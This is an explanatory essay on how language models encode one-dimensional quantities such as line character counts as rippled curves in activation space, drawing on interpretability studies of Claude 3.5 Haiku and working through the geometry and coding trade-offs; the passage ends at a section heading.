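# Why one-dimensional quantities embed as rippled curves in high-dimensional activation space

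## Numbers as points in a network's activation space

A neural network computes with lists of numbers. Researchers call the list that an input produces at a given layer its activation vector. A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, so each activation vector is a point in the layer's activation space. Researchers can therefore study what a network represents by looking at which inputs land close together and what shape a family of related inputs makes. When a language model represents a single number, such as a year, a length or a count, the vectors for different values often lie on a curve that bends back and forth through a handful of dimensions, instead of the straight line one might expect. As a result, the vectors for two distant values can be more alike than the vectors for two values a moderate distance apart.

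The running example is a count of characters. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words, each given to the model as an integer) and predicts the next one. In a document with lines of fixed width, the next token is sometimes a line break, and to predict it, the model must estimate how full the current line is. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). They define the character count at a token as the number of characters since the last line break, including the token itself. They wrapped their test texts at widths from 15 to 150 characters and tracked counts from 1 to 150. The input doesn't include the count, so the model has to compute and store it.

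### One vector for each value

A transformer, the standard design for language models, stores quantities in its residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the stream at each token position as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all layers so far. Each layer takes its input from this sum through a linear map and adds its output back in. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It has no preferred axes, because one could rotate the whole space, and every weight matrix that acts on it to match, without changing the model's behavior. A single coordinate therefore means little by itself. It is more useful to look at lengths and angles, which rotation doesn't change.

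At any one token the residual stream carries a great deal besides the character count, such as the identity of the word and the topic of the passage. To isolate the count, one collects many tokens that share a count c and averages their activation vectors:

μ_c = (1/n_c) × (the sum of the activation vectors of the n_c tokens with count c)

Averaging the activation vectors that share a character count c gives the mean activation vector for c. Repeating this for every count gives 150 vectors. A scalar code is a rule that assigns a vector to each value of a single number, so the 150 means are an estimate of the model's scalar code for the character count. Averaging removes whatever is unrelated to the count but keeps anything that varies with it.

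A clean curve of means does not establish that each token sits near the curve. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026), which applies the same averaging to other ordered quantities, points out that the means describe only the centres of clouds of points. The individual tokens behind one mean may scatter widely, or fall into several clumps with nothing in the middle.

### Tools for comparing the vectors

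The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Dividing it by the product of the vectors' lengths gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity matrix lists the cosine similarity or the inner product for every pair of values. For the character count, the matrix has 150 rows and 150 columns and is usually drawn as a heat map, with a bright diagonal where each value is compared with itself.

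The inner-product version of this table determines the arrangement of the points up to a rotation or a mirror image, because it fixes every distance between them. The squared distance between two points equals the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their inner product. The cosine version keeps only the vectors' directions. Both versions depend on where the origin is, and researchers commonly subtract the average of all the vectors before comparing them.

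To see the shape, researchers use principal component analysis (PCA). In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) define the first component as the direction along which the data vary most, and each later component as the direction perpendicular to all earlier ones that captures the most remaining variation. If a few components account for nearly all the variation, the vectors are close to having low rank. Rank is the number of independent dimensions that a set of vectors or a matrix uses. For the 150 character-count means, six components account for 95% of the variation.

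A plot of the top two or three components shows only a projection of the full arrangement. Earlier work had plotted a model's vectors for weekdays and months in two dimensions and found circles. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) added a third component and found that the curves also rise and fall along it.

The last tool is the linear readout, a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, possibly followed by a threshold. The layers of a transformer take their input from the residual stream through linear maps, so later layers can directly use any quantity that a linear readout can recover. Researchers fit their own readouts, called linear probes, to test whether the information is there. Gurnee and colleagues report that a probe for the character count reaches an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect prediction) after an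 early layer. They add that this does not show that the counts lie along a line. A probe needs only one direction in which the vectors advance steadily with the count, and its success doesn't show how they vary in the other directions. On a spiral staircase, for example, you can tell how far up someone has climbed from their height alone, even though the path curves all the way up.

### Three ways to lay out 150 values

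The simplest scalar code for the counts from 1 to 150 is a straight line, which represents each count c as c times a fixed direction u. This uses one dimension, and a linear readout recovers the count. All 150 vectors point the same way, so every entry of their cosine similarity matrix is 1. If the mean vector, 75.5u, is subtracted first, the matrix splits into four square blocks, with similarity 1 between counts in the same half of the range and −1 between counts in different halves. The plain inner products form a smooth gradient, and none of these matrices has stripes.

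At the other extreme, each value could have its own axis. Count 1 is a unit step along the first axis, count 2 a unit step along the second, and so on through 150 dimensions. The similarity matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. Every vector is the same distance (the square root of 2) from every other, so this code keeps all the values apart but does not represent their order, and 42 is no closer to 43 than to 140.

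Between these lies a curve in a few dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues regard 150 axes as wasteful and a single line as not expressive enough, and what they found in the model was a curve. A made-up example with five coordinates shows what such a code looks like. Let an angle θ grow evenly from 0° at count 1 to 180° at count 150, and give each count the vector

v_c = (1/√5) × (1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ)

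All these vectors have length 1. The first coordinate is constant, and each of the other four is a Fourier mode, meaning a sine or cosine of the encoded value at a single frequency. When two counts differ by an angle δ, the cosine similarity of their vectors is (1 + 2 cos δ + 2 cos 2δ)/5, so it depends only on how far apart the counts are. The table compares this similarity with those for the straight line (before subtracting any average) and for separate axes.

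| Difference between two counts | Straight line | One axis per value | Five-coordinate curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 87 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 119 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 149 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |

Neighbouring counts have nearly identical vectors. As the gap between two counts widens, the similarity between their vectors falls to zero, becomes negative, and then rises above zero again for the most distant pair. A heat map of these similarities has a bright band along the diagonal, a dark band on either side, and a faint brightening in the two far corners.

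### Rippling and ringing

Ringing is this alternation between negative and positive similarity as two values move apart. Gurnee and colleagues take the word from signal processing, where it means an oscillation that follows a sharp peak. Rippling is the repeated bending of the curve through its dimensions. In the example, as the count runs from 1 to 150, cos θ falls throughout, sin θ rises and then falls, cos 2θ falls and then rises, and sin 2θ rises, falls below zero and rises again.

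The pattern of similarities and the shape of the curve are the same fact because each determines the other, up to a rotation or a mirror image. Moving along the curve from the vector for count 1, the similarity to that vector drops below zero when the curve has turned more than 90° from its starting direction, and becomes positive again when the curve has swung part of the way back. In a plane, a curve of equal-length vectors can come back only by completing a circle and running into its starting point, or by passing back through points already used for other values. With more dimensions, the curve can swing back without touching itself.

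The signs of the similarities depend on the origin. Adding the same large vector to every point makes all the similarities positive without changing the curve's shape. In the five-coordinate example, dropping the constant first coordinate lowers the similarities, so the rebound at the far end climbs only to zero. The curve's bending explains why similarity falls and rebounds, but whether the rebound crosses zero depends partly on what one subtracts from the points beforehand.

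Such a curve has an intrinsic dimension of one, since a single number (the count) is enough to locate a point on it. The number of dimensions it occupies, sometimes called its extrinsic dimension, is larger: five in the example and about six for the measured character count, compared with the 150 that separate axes would require. Modell and colleagues explain why the intrinsic dimension should be one. If the values of a quantity and the directions that represent them correspond one-to-one and continuously, then an interval of values must become an unbroken curve that does not cross itself, and a cycle of values must become a loop. The argument does not determine how much the curve bends. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, Modell and colleagues plotted the vectors for the years 1900 to 1999 in three dimensions and found a winding curve. The order of the years along it matched the calendar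 almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

### Why the curve ripples

A neural network can represent more features (properties of the input, such as "is written in French") than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this, known as superposition, in small trained networks. Because there are too few perpendicular directions for all the features, some directions overlap, and a readout along one also picks up the features that overlap with it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this effect, usually called interference, in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. If we treat each count as its own feature, 150 features share about six dimensions, and Gurnee and colleagues identify ringing with the interference among them.

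That redescribes the pattern, but it does not explain why the overlaps alternate in sign so regularly, or why a network would learn this curve rather than another. The explanation determines whether such a curve is evidence about what the network needs, the text it learned from, or the way researchers plotted it. There are three possible explanations, and more than one could be right.

- **A trade-off.** Gurnee and colleagues argue that a rippled curve is the best compromise between using few dimensions and keeping different values distinguishable, in a form that linear operations can still work with.
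- **Text statistics.** Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove for simple word-embedding models that if the rate at which two words occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between the values they name, then the learned vectors vary as sine waves, a result that *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends to other kinds of symmetry.
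- **The analysis method.** Dyer and Kording, discussing a 2023 paper by Shinn, warn that PCA produces oscillating components from almost any data that vary smoothly, so that some of the waves in a plot may come from PCA itself.

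## The character-count curve measured in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues measured the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku and first published their results in October 2025. They took varied prose, removed every line break, and inserted new ones at the last word boundary that kept each line within k characters. They did this with k set to each multiple of 5 from 15 to 150, which gave 28 versions of the text. Because k does not appear in the input, the model has to infer it from earlier lines. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

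Their tests repeatedly use one prompt whose lines are at most 50 characters wide. Its unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", is 42 characters long, which leaves room for eight more. The next word, "aluminum", takes up ten with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the correct next token is a line break. The model gives it a probability of 0.79.

### Why a good linear probe does not imply a straight line

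The linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 (numbering layers from 0) predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, this R² would correspond to a typical error of about five characters.

The count can be predicted just as well from the five-coordinate curve in the previous section, even though that curve isn't straight. Its cos θ coordinate falls steadily as the count rises, flattening a little at both ends. That coordinate alone predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, by coincidence the same figure as in Haiku. A weighted sum of all five coordinates gets above 0.999.

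The researchers began with one-dimensional linear probes and made little progress, partly because they didn't yet know that the model represents the character count and the line width separately.

### The curve in averages, features and probes

To find the curve's shape, the researchers averaged the residual stream after layer 2 at each of the 150 character counts and ran PCA on the 150 mean vectors. Six components capture 95% of the variance. The curve looks like a helix in the first three and makes a more complicated twist in the other three.

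Gurnee and colleagues had found the quantity by a different method, using a sparse dictionary. This is a long list of directions, called features, learned without labels so that each activation vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. Each feature has an encoder, which determines how active the feature is for a given activation vector, and a decoder, which is the direction it contributes to the sum. Their dictionary was a crosscoder, a type that covers several layers at once, and had 10 million features. They computed the average activity of every feature at each character count and found ten whose activity varied smoothly and strongly with the count.

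A feature's tuning curve is its average activity at each character count. The tuning curves of the ten features each have a single hump. At most counts two features are active, and as the count increases, one weakens while the next strengthens. On the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, for example, one active feature responds to counts of about 35 to 55 and the other to counts of about 45 to 65. The humps get wider as the count increases, a pattern known as dilation, so the features distinguish counts near the start of a line more finely than counts near the end of a long one.

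The ten features and the curve of means describe the same object. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone and averaged the results, they got a curve that closely follows the original, with slight kinks near the directions of the individual features. Ten features can represent 150 values because two or three are active at a time, in varying proportions.

Dictionaries of three different sizes gave very similar tuning curves, including the widening, which suggests that the division of the continuous curve into ten humps is not arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues hypothesize that the start of the line anchors the first feature and so fixes the rest.

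They also trained a supervised classifier that assigns a probability to each of the 150 counts. It uses one weight vector per count, so it amounts to 150 logistic probes. Its root mean squared error after layer 1 is 5 characters. Six principal components capture 82% of the variance of the weight vectors, compared with 95% for the mean activations. The share may be lower because a classifier has to amplify differences between neighbouring counts that are small in the means. Whatever the reason, six dimensions contain most of the variance but not all of the code for character count.

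Averaged over tokens with a given count, each probe's response peaks at the probe's own count, falls off, and then rebounds. A heat map of all the probes shows a bright diagonal that broadens toward high counts, with two faint bands on each side. The same ringing appears in the cosine similarities among the mean vectors, among the probes' weight vectors, and among the decoders of the ten features.

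The three sets of vectors come from the same activations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent experiments would be. However, averaging over tokens can't have caused the ringing in the decoders, because the dictionary learned from individual activations and had no access to the count. The ringing also appears in similarities between the vectors, so it isn't only a feature of PCA plots.

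### Removing the curve and moving along it

As Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, earlier researchers have repeatedly cautioned that accurate probes alone do not show that a model uses what the probes decode. Gurnee and colleagues therefore intervened on the activations in two ways.

The first intervention was an ablation. In a single early layer, the researchers zeroed the part of the activations lying in the count subspace, which is spanned by the top k principal components of the means. For comparison, they did the same with a random k-dimensional subspace. They then measured the loss, which is the model's penalty for giving a low probability to the correct next token. Removing the count subspace raised the loss substantially when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise.

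Removing a subspace is a blunt method because, in a network with superposition, the subspace may also carry unrelated features that would be removed with it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that it is less serious here, because the character count is present at nearly every token, which leaves little room for other features to share its directions. The removal caused only narrow damage, which supports their argument.

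The second intervention changed the count and left everything else alone. At the end of the aluminum prompt, where the true count is 42, they subtracted the mean vector for 42 and added the mean vector for some other count c:

patched activation = original activation − μ₄₂ + μ_c

The researchers swept c over the range of counts and applied the change in three adjacent early layers at the last two tokens, "also" and "called". They kept the count at "also" six characters lower so that the two would be consistent. The swap changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when restricted to the six-dimensional subspace, so those six dimensions are enough to control the decision in this prompt.

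Together the two tests are good evidence that the model reads the count from this subspace, but they are less informative about the ripples. Removing the subspace removes both the curve's steady advance with the count and its ripples, and swapping μ₄₂ for μ_c changes both at once. A model that read the count along only one direction could give similar results. Testing the ripples separately would require moving an activation along the best linear direction while holding the other five dimensions fixed, or the reverse.

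### An attention head that rotates the curve

The step where the model compares the count with the line width provides better evidence that it uses the extra dimensions. Attention heads move information between tokens in a transformer. A head computes a query vector by applying a linear map to the residual stream at the current token, and key vectors by applying a different linear map to the stream at each earlier token. The larger the inner product of the query with a key, the more the head copies from that earlier token.

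At each line break, the model has another family of features that represent the number of characters since the previous break, which is the width of the line. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for line width at these tokens, to match the 150 for character count. They compared every count probe with every width probe, first in the residual stream and then after passing them through the query and key maps of an attention head that responds to the approaching end of the line.

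In the residual stream, the probe for a count i is most similar to the probe for the equal width, k = i, but their cosine similarity is only about 0.25, so the two curves mostly occupy different directions. The head's maps bring the curves into a shared space and rotate one relative to the other by a few characters. The best match for a count i is then a width slightly larger than i, with a cosine similarity close to 1. A randomly chosen head in the same layer shows almost no structure in the same comparison.

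In the aluminum prompt, the query at "called" represents a count of 42, and after the rotation it lines up with the keys of lines slightly longer than 42 characters. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, and weakly when there is plenty of room. Because the whole curve turns by the same offset, one pair of maps works for any line width. A linear map can slide only some rippled curves along themselves in this way, so the head's behaviour limits what kind of curve the model could have learned.

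The ringing carries over into the comparison, so a count also has a small secondary match with widths far from it. This does little harm because attention weights come from a softmax, which exponentiates the inner products and rescales them to sum to 1, suppressing the secondary match relative to the main one. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found similar bands in heads that compare a current position with a target length. There too, similarity falls away from the diagonal and then rises slightly toward the corners.

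The model has several of these boundary heads, each with a different offset. One head alone would be ambiguous, since the first head's output is about the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. That output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, while a second head's changes most between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. Each head's output lies close to a straight line, but their sum is a curve in two dimensions, with successive counts of remaining characters spaced evenly along it.

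The model builds the character count in much the same way. In layer 0, each contributing head writes its output roughly along a single ray, and the curve appears only in the sum of these outputs. The outputs of five such heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Heads in layer 1 receive input that is already curved, and their outputs are curved too. With eleven heads from both layers, the R² rises to 0.97. A head's output is a weighted combination of its inputs after a linear map, so a single head can add little curvature that the inputs lack. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a strongly curved code needs several heads working together, at least where the network's MLP layers contribute little. For the character count, attention heads have about four times the effect of the MLP layers.

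### Other counts in the same model

The same model represents several other small integers, which allows a rough comparison.

| Quantity | Range examined | Principal components | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters in the line so far | 1 to 150 | 6 hold 95% of the variance | Helix in the first three, a further twist in the next three |
| Characters remaining in the line | Below 40 | 2 hold 92% | Curve in a plane |
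| Characters in a single token | 1 to 14 | 3 hold 70% | Circle that also rises and falls |
| Row or column number in a table | Larger synthetic tables | 3 plotted | Closed-looking curve like the seam of a baseball |

The characters-remaining subspace passed the same two causal tests as the character count. Removing it mainly hurt the prediction of line breaks, and swapping one value for another in the aluminum prompt changed the prediction. The vectors for token lengths come from the embedding matrix, the table of initial vectors that the model looks up before any layer runs. The vectors for successive lengths still bend, even though no attention head has done any counting at that point. The probes for table rows and columns also show ringing in their similarities.

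Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a quantity with a smaller range needs fewer dimensions. The first two rows of the table fit this. So does a measurement about 90% of the way through the model, where the model has to compare the characters remaining with the length of the next token. They averaged the activations there for each value from 1 to 15 of both quantities. The two sets of means lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and curve only moderately.

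The perpendicular arrangement makes the final decision easy for a linear readout. Adding the vector for the space remaining to the vector for the next token's length gives a point for each combination, and a flat plane separates the combinations where the token fits from those where it does not. On real text, that plane achieved an AUC of 0.91, which means it ranks a random position where a break belongs above a random position where one does not 91% of the time. Some of the remaining error comes from the model's uncertainty about which word comes next.

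Token length fits the suggestion less well. It has the smallest range in the table, yet three components hold only 70% of its variance. One possible reason, unrelated to coding efficiency, is that the tokens of one length are a particular set of words and fragments, and whatever else they have in common affects their average. The share of variance in the top components thus depends on how well the averaging has cancelled these other properties. Also, four quantities from different parts of one model are too few to establish how the number of dimensions grows with the range.

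### What averages and a single model leave open

Averaging activations by character count can mix in the effect of line width. A count of 10 occurs at all 28 line widths in the data, but a count of 140 occurs only at the three widths of 140 characters or more. The mean vectors for high counts therefore come only from wide text, and anything in the activations that depends on width can affect the curve. Gurnee and colleagues found that line width is represented at the line breaks, which should limit this effect. But they also found three features that respond to counts of roughly 20 to 45 and depend differently on width. One is active at every width, another is more active in wide text, and a third is most active when the line is about to end. The mean vector for a count of 30 averages over these cases.

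It is also unknown how widely individual tokens scatter around the means in Haiku, but results from a different model suggest that the scatter can be large. Todd and colleagues repeated the averaging in Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights are public. Three components account for 96.8% of the variance of the means, which again form a helix, but an ideal helix fitted to the individual tokens captured only 69% of the variance. Part of that gap may come from the means not forming a perfect helix. The scatter could well be smaller in Haiku, since the best linear probe for the count had an R² of 0.985 there, compared with 0.86 in Llama.

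Averaging can also make a curve look smoother than it is. Suppose that every token lies exactly on the model's curve, but at the point for an estimated count that misses the true one by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of σ characters. Averaging the tokens with the same true count then shrinks a wave of period P by the factor

exp(−2π²σ²/P²)

With σ = 5, the error of the logistic probes, a wave that repeats every 50 characters keeps 82% of its height, and one that repeats every 20 characters keeps only 29%. The model's own estimate may be more accurate than the probes' reading of it, which would make the loss smaller. But fine ripples could exist in the activations and barely show up in the 150 means, so six dimensions may be an underestimate. Gurnee and colleagues say they did not study how the model handles uncertainty in its count.

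Measurements on a single trained model can't establish why the curve has this shape, because several possible causes were present at once. Haiku had a limited number of dimensions, a task that rewards telling nearby counts apart, and training text with its own statistics. Separating these influences would require training models with one of them changed and the others held fixed. Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers cannot rerun the measurements. They can apply the method to openly available models, as *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* does with the same line-wrapping set-up.

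## What resolution, few dimensions and linear readout each require

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a code for 150 values has to trade off three requirements. They say a useful code must keep adjacent values far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, fit in few dimensions, and let later parts of the network use the value through linear maps. We can use simple arithmetic to check how well a straight line, separate axes and a curve meet each requirement.

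### The length of a straight line

Suppose noise shifts every activation vector at random, with standard deviation σ in each direction. If two adjacent counts are a distance d = 4σ apart, a threshold halfway between them gives the wrong answer 2.3% of the time. Placing 150 counts on a straight line then takes a length of 149d, or 596σ. If the line starts one step from the origin, the vector for 150 is 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Centring the line on the origin reduces the longest vector to 74.5d, or 298σ, which is the shortest it can be.

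Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a choice between an enormous range of vector lengths, which causes problems in a transformer, and poor resolution between neighbours. They add that normalisation makes this worse. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) describes the usual procedure, LayerNorm, as a projection that removes one fixed direction, followed by a rescaling that gives all vectors the same length.

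After rescaling, only a vector's direction matters, so a ray from the origin collapses to a single point. A line that misses the origin becomes an arc of less than 180°, however long the line is. Counts spaced evenly along the line crowd together towards the ends of the arc. Even with the best placement of the line, the last two counts are only 0.39° apart.

A curve that bends through more dimensions avoids this limit. The five-coordinate example from the first section also has vectors of equal length, but its path over the sphere is 255° long, with even steps of 1.7°. A path built the same way from a constant and K pairs of Fourier modes has a length of π√(K(K+1)/3) radians, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions.

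The limit of π applies strictly only if the count makes up most of the activation vector. In a real residual stream, the count shares the vector with everything else at that token, and normalisation divides by the length of the whole vector. When the count contributes a small part of that length, rescaling hardly bends the line. But the longer the line gets, the more normalisation shrinks everything else in the vector.

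### What separate axes give up

If each count has its own axis, vectors of length 2.8σ are enough to keep any two counts 4σ apart. But this uses 150 dimensions for a single quantity, in a space that must also represent many others.

Separate axes are also not robust to errors in the estimate, a drawback that Gurnee and colleagues mention only in a footnote. If the model miscounts 42 characters as 43, the resulting vector is perpendicular to the correct one, so a later layer tuned to 42 receives no signal. Separate axes also make learning slow, because a readout needs a separate weight for every count and an example at 42 doesn't help it learn the weight for 43. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias*, developed a theory of how well a readout generalises from few examples, and found that this depends on how well the code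 matches the task. A code with similar vectors for neighbouring counts is a better match for a response that changes gradually with the count.

### Which responses a linear readout can produce

Write the code as v(c) = (v₁(c), …, vₙ(c)), where each coordinate is a function of the count c. A linear readout with weights w₁, …, wₙ then responds to the count as

r(c) = w₁v₁(c) + … + wₙvₙ(c)

The possible readouts are therefore exactly the weighted sums of the coordinate functions. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) gives this in matrix form. If a matrix X has one row per condition and one column per neuron, every linear readout is Xw for some list of weights w. With 150 counts and n dimensions, at most n of these readouts are linearly independent, whereas giving each count its own axis allows any pattern of responses across the counts.

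If the code has a single coordinate that increases with the count, every linear readout either rises or falls throughout. A threshold on it can separate counts above 42 from the rest, but it can't separate 42 from both 41 and 43. The general result concerns sign rank, the smallest number of dimensions in which linear thresholds through the origin can reproduce a given table of yes-or-no answers. *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (2015) gives a sign rank of exactly three for the table that isolates each of N items, for any N of at least four. One of those dimensions can be a constant, which allows thresholds that don't pass through the origin. Isolating every value therefore takes only two varying coordinates, whether there are 150 values or a million.

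A flat cut can separate one point from all the others only if that point lies outside the convex hull of the others, the smallest convex shape that contains them. When the points lie on a straight line, only the two end points meet this condition, whereas every point on a circle does.

### How much room a circle leaves

Put the 150 counts at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, so that adjacent counts are 2.4° apart. The best readout for 42 points straight at 42. It responds with 1 to that count and with cos(2π/150) to its neighbours, so the margin is

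1 − cos(2π/150) ≈ 0.0009

The threshold has to fall inside this gap of 0.0009 of the radius, while neighbours are 0.042 of the radius apart, nearly fifty times as far. As the number of values N grows, the distance between neighbours shrinks like 1/N, but the margin shrinks like 1/N². Göös, Harms and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Sign-Rank of k-Hamming Distance is Constant* that a small sign rank does not guarantee a large margin.

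More Fourier modes widen the gap. With K pairs, cos θ and sin θ up to cos Kθ and sin Kθ, the possible readouts are the trigonometric polynomials of degree K:

r(θ) = a₀ + a₁ cos θ + b₁ sin θ + … + a_K cos Kθ + b_K sin Kθ

The constant a₀ comes from a constant coordinate or a movable threshold. Higher frequencies let the response rise and fall faster, so it can form a narrower bump. If all K pairs have equal weight and the readout points at the target count, the response first reaches zero 75/(K+1) counts away, which is 37.5 counts for the circle (K = 1), about 19 for three pairs and about 7 for ten. The ringing is the response's oscillation beyond that distance.

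The table shows how long the longest vector must be, in units of the noise σ, to meet the 4σ standard above on two tasks: telling a count from its neighbour, and isolating each count with a single threshold.

| Code for 150 counts | Dimensions | Length to tell neighbours apart | Length to isolate each count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, centred | 1 | 298σ | Impossible |
| Circle | 2 | 96σ | 4,560σ |
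| 3 Fourier pairs | 6 | 44σ | 980σ |
| 10 Fourier pairs | 20 | 15σ | 120σ |
| One axis per count | 150 | 2.8σ | 4σ |

Line-breaking doesn't seem to require isolating single counts. Haiku's features respond to ranges of about 20 counts, and the 150 probes are off by about five characters. In principle, ranges are no harder to pick out than single values. Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023), in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, studied output layers that switch thousands of labels on or off at once, such as the diagnostic codes for a hospital record. Applied to a count, their theorem implies that a constant plus K Fourier pairs can produce every on/off pattern that switches at most 2K times between the first value and the last, and no others. A circle (K = 1) with a movable threshold can therefore pick out any unbroken range, such as 35 to 55, and three pairs can pick out three separate ranges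 at once.

So two dimensions are enough to isolate a count or a range of counts, and further dimensions leave more room for noise. Grivas and colleagues saw the effect of having too few dimensions in practice. When they added labels without adding dimensions, the regions for some combinations of labels became too small for their solver to detect. Adding 16 randomly initialised dimensions made the regions larger. Their Fourier layer was also more prone to tiny regions than an ordinary learned layer, so Fourier modes are not necessarily the best use of a given number of dimensions.

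### Comparing two counts

The boundary heads in Haiku compare a character count i with a line width k by taking an inner product, which Gurnee and colleagues give as a separate reason for extra dimensions. If both quantities lie along a line, the inner product is i × k up to constants. For a count of 42, a width of 50 scores 2,100 and a width of 100 scores 4,200, so the largest width always gets the highest score, however full the current line is.

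Using a nonlinear scale in one dimension doesn't help. If the coordinates are any functions f(i) and g(k), the score is f(i)g(k). For a given count i, the best-matching width k has the largest g if f(i) is positive and the smallest g if f(i) is negative, so at most two values of g can ever give the highest score. Two dimensions solve the problem, because two points on a unit circle have the inner product cos(θᵢ − θₖ), which is largest when the angles agree.

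A circle isn't the only two-dimensional solution. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) uses a "layer-norm hash", which normalises the vector (x, 1, −x, −1). This has four coordinates but only two independent ones, and it is simply a straight line that misses the origin, bent into an arc by normalisation. The inner product for two numbers q and k is

(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

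and it equals 1 only when q = k. So a network could compare counts exactly with no ripples at all, given enough precision. For 149 and 150 the score falls short of 1 by about one billionth. An attention head that should weight the right value ten times as heavily as its neighbour would have to multiply its scores by more than two billion. On the circle the factor is about 2,600, and with three Fourier pairs about 560. The need to compare counts explains the second dimension, and the other four have to come from resolution.

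### A code that meets all three requirements without a curve

Binary digits are a harder test of the argument. In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) store integers in the residual stream as binary digits and check whether two are equal with an inner product. Eight digits are enough for 150 counts. If each digit is written as +1 or −1, a count has an inner product of 8 with itself and at most 6 with any other count. Vectors of length 5.7σ are long enough to tell any two counts apart, and 16σ is long enough to isolate each count with a threshold. A linear probe would also recover the count perfectly, since the count is a weighted sum of its digits.

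This eight-dimensional code has far better resolution than the six-dimensional curve and does far better on the readouts considered so far. So low dimension, good resolution and linear readout do not by themselves explain why the curve is smooth.

Binary digits can give neighbouring numbers very different vectors. The numbers 127 and 128 are 01111111 and 10000000, which become exactly opposite vectors, so a miscount of one character can reverse every coordinate. A Gray code fixes this by ordering the binary strings so that successive numbers differ in only one digit. But in the standard version, 1 and 126 also differ in only one digit, so a small disturbance could produce a large error.

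The argument for a curve therefore also requires that nearby values have similar vectors. Gurnee and colleagues assume this in their mathematical model. They start with a desired similarity matrix in which each vector is similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to vectors further away, then look for the best approximation in few dimensions. The assumption is reasonable for a language model whose count is often off by several characters, but much of the curve's smoothness comes from it.

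### What "optimal" has to specify

Gurnee and colleagues call rippled curves optimal, but making that claim precise requires specifying how heavily to penalize each kind of error, how much noise there is, and how heavily to penalize each added dimension. The table above shows how much the answer depends on the noise and the task. For telling neighbours apart, a circle is enough if vectors are 100σ long. At 50σ a circle is not enough, but three Fourier pairs are. For isolating every count, even ten pairs are too few at either length. The optimality result is a least-squares fit to a chosen similarity matrix with the number of dimensions fixed in advance, so it can't explain why Haiku uses about six dimensions.

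The right loss also depends on what later layers compute. *How behavioral constraints may determine optimal sensory representations* derives the best tuning curves from the functions that downstream neurons have to approximate. The best curves depend on how many of these functions there are and how strongly they are correlated, and a few curves are enough when the functions are similar. If Haiku's later layers needed only the count itself, one dimension would be enough, but nobody has listed which functions of the count they need.

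A different constraint can lead to a different kind of optimal code. In *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025) weigh energy consumption against coding efficiency in populations of neurons and derive a power law that experimenters had already observed in the cortex. They also prove that high-dimensional population codes withstand noise even when they are very sensitive to small changes in the input, contrary to the common belief that such codes must be smooth. Their result doesn't carry over directly to six dimensions, but it is a reason not to assume that every good code must be smooth.

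Linear readout is the least strict of the three requirements, because later layers can also decode nonlinearly. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) treats both linear readout and simple nonlinear readouts, such as a response that depends on distance from a stored pattern, as things a single downstream neuron could do. In a transformer, the MLP layers apply a nonlinear function to many linear readouts and then add up the results. Subtracting a unit that switches on above 42 from one that switches on above 41 is enough to isolate 42 on a straight line. This answers the objection that a line can't isolate interior values, but not the objection about its length, since no decoder can recover a difference that noise has erased. An attention head is more restricted, because it multiplies linear readouts of two tokens before any nonlinearity acts on the result. The requirement is therefore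 strongest for the boundary heads, where two dimensions would be enough if noise were low.

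## How cutting a similarity matrix to low rank produces ringing

The toy model behind Gurnee and colleagues' optimality claim places the values on a circle. With as many dimensions as values, it is easy to give the vectors the desired similarities, high between neighbours and zero otherwise. Ringing appears when the vectors have to fit into about five dimensions. A circle doesn't represent character counts faithfully, because they have two ends, but it gives every value the same arrangement of neighbours and makes the algebra exact.

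### The starting similarities

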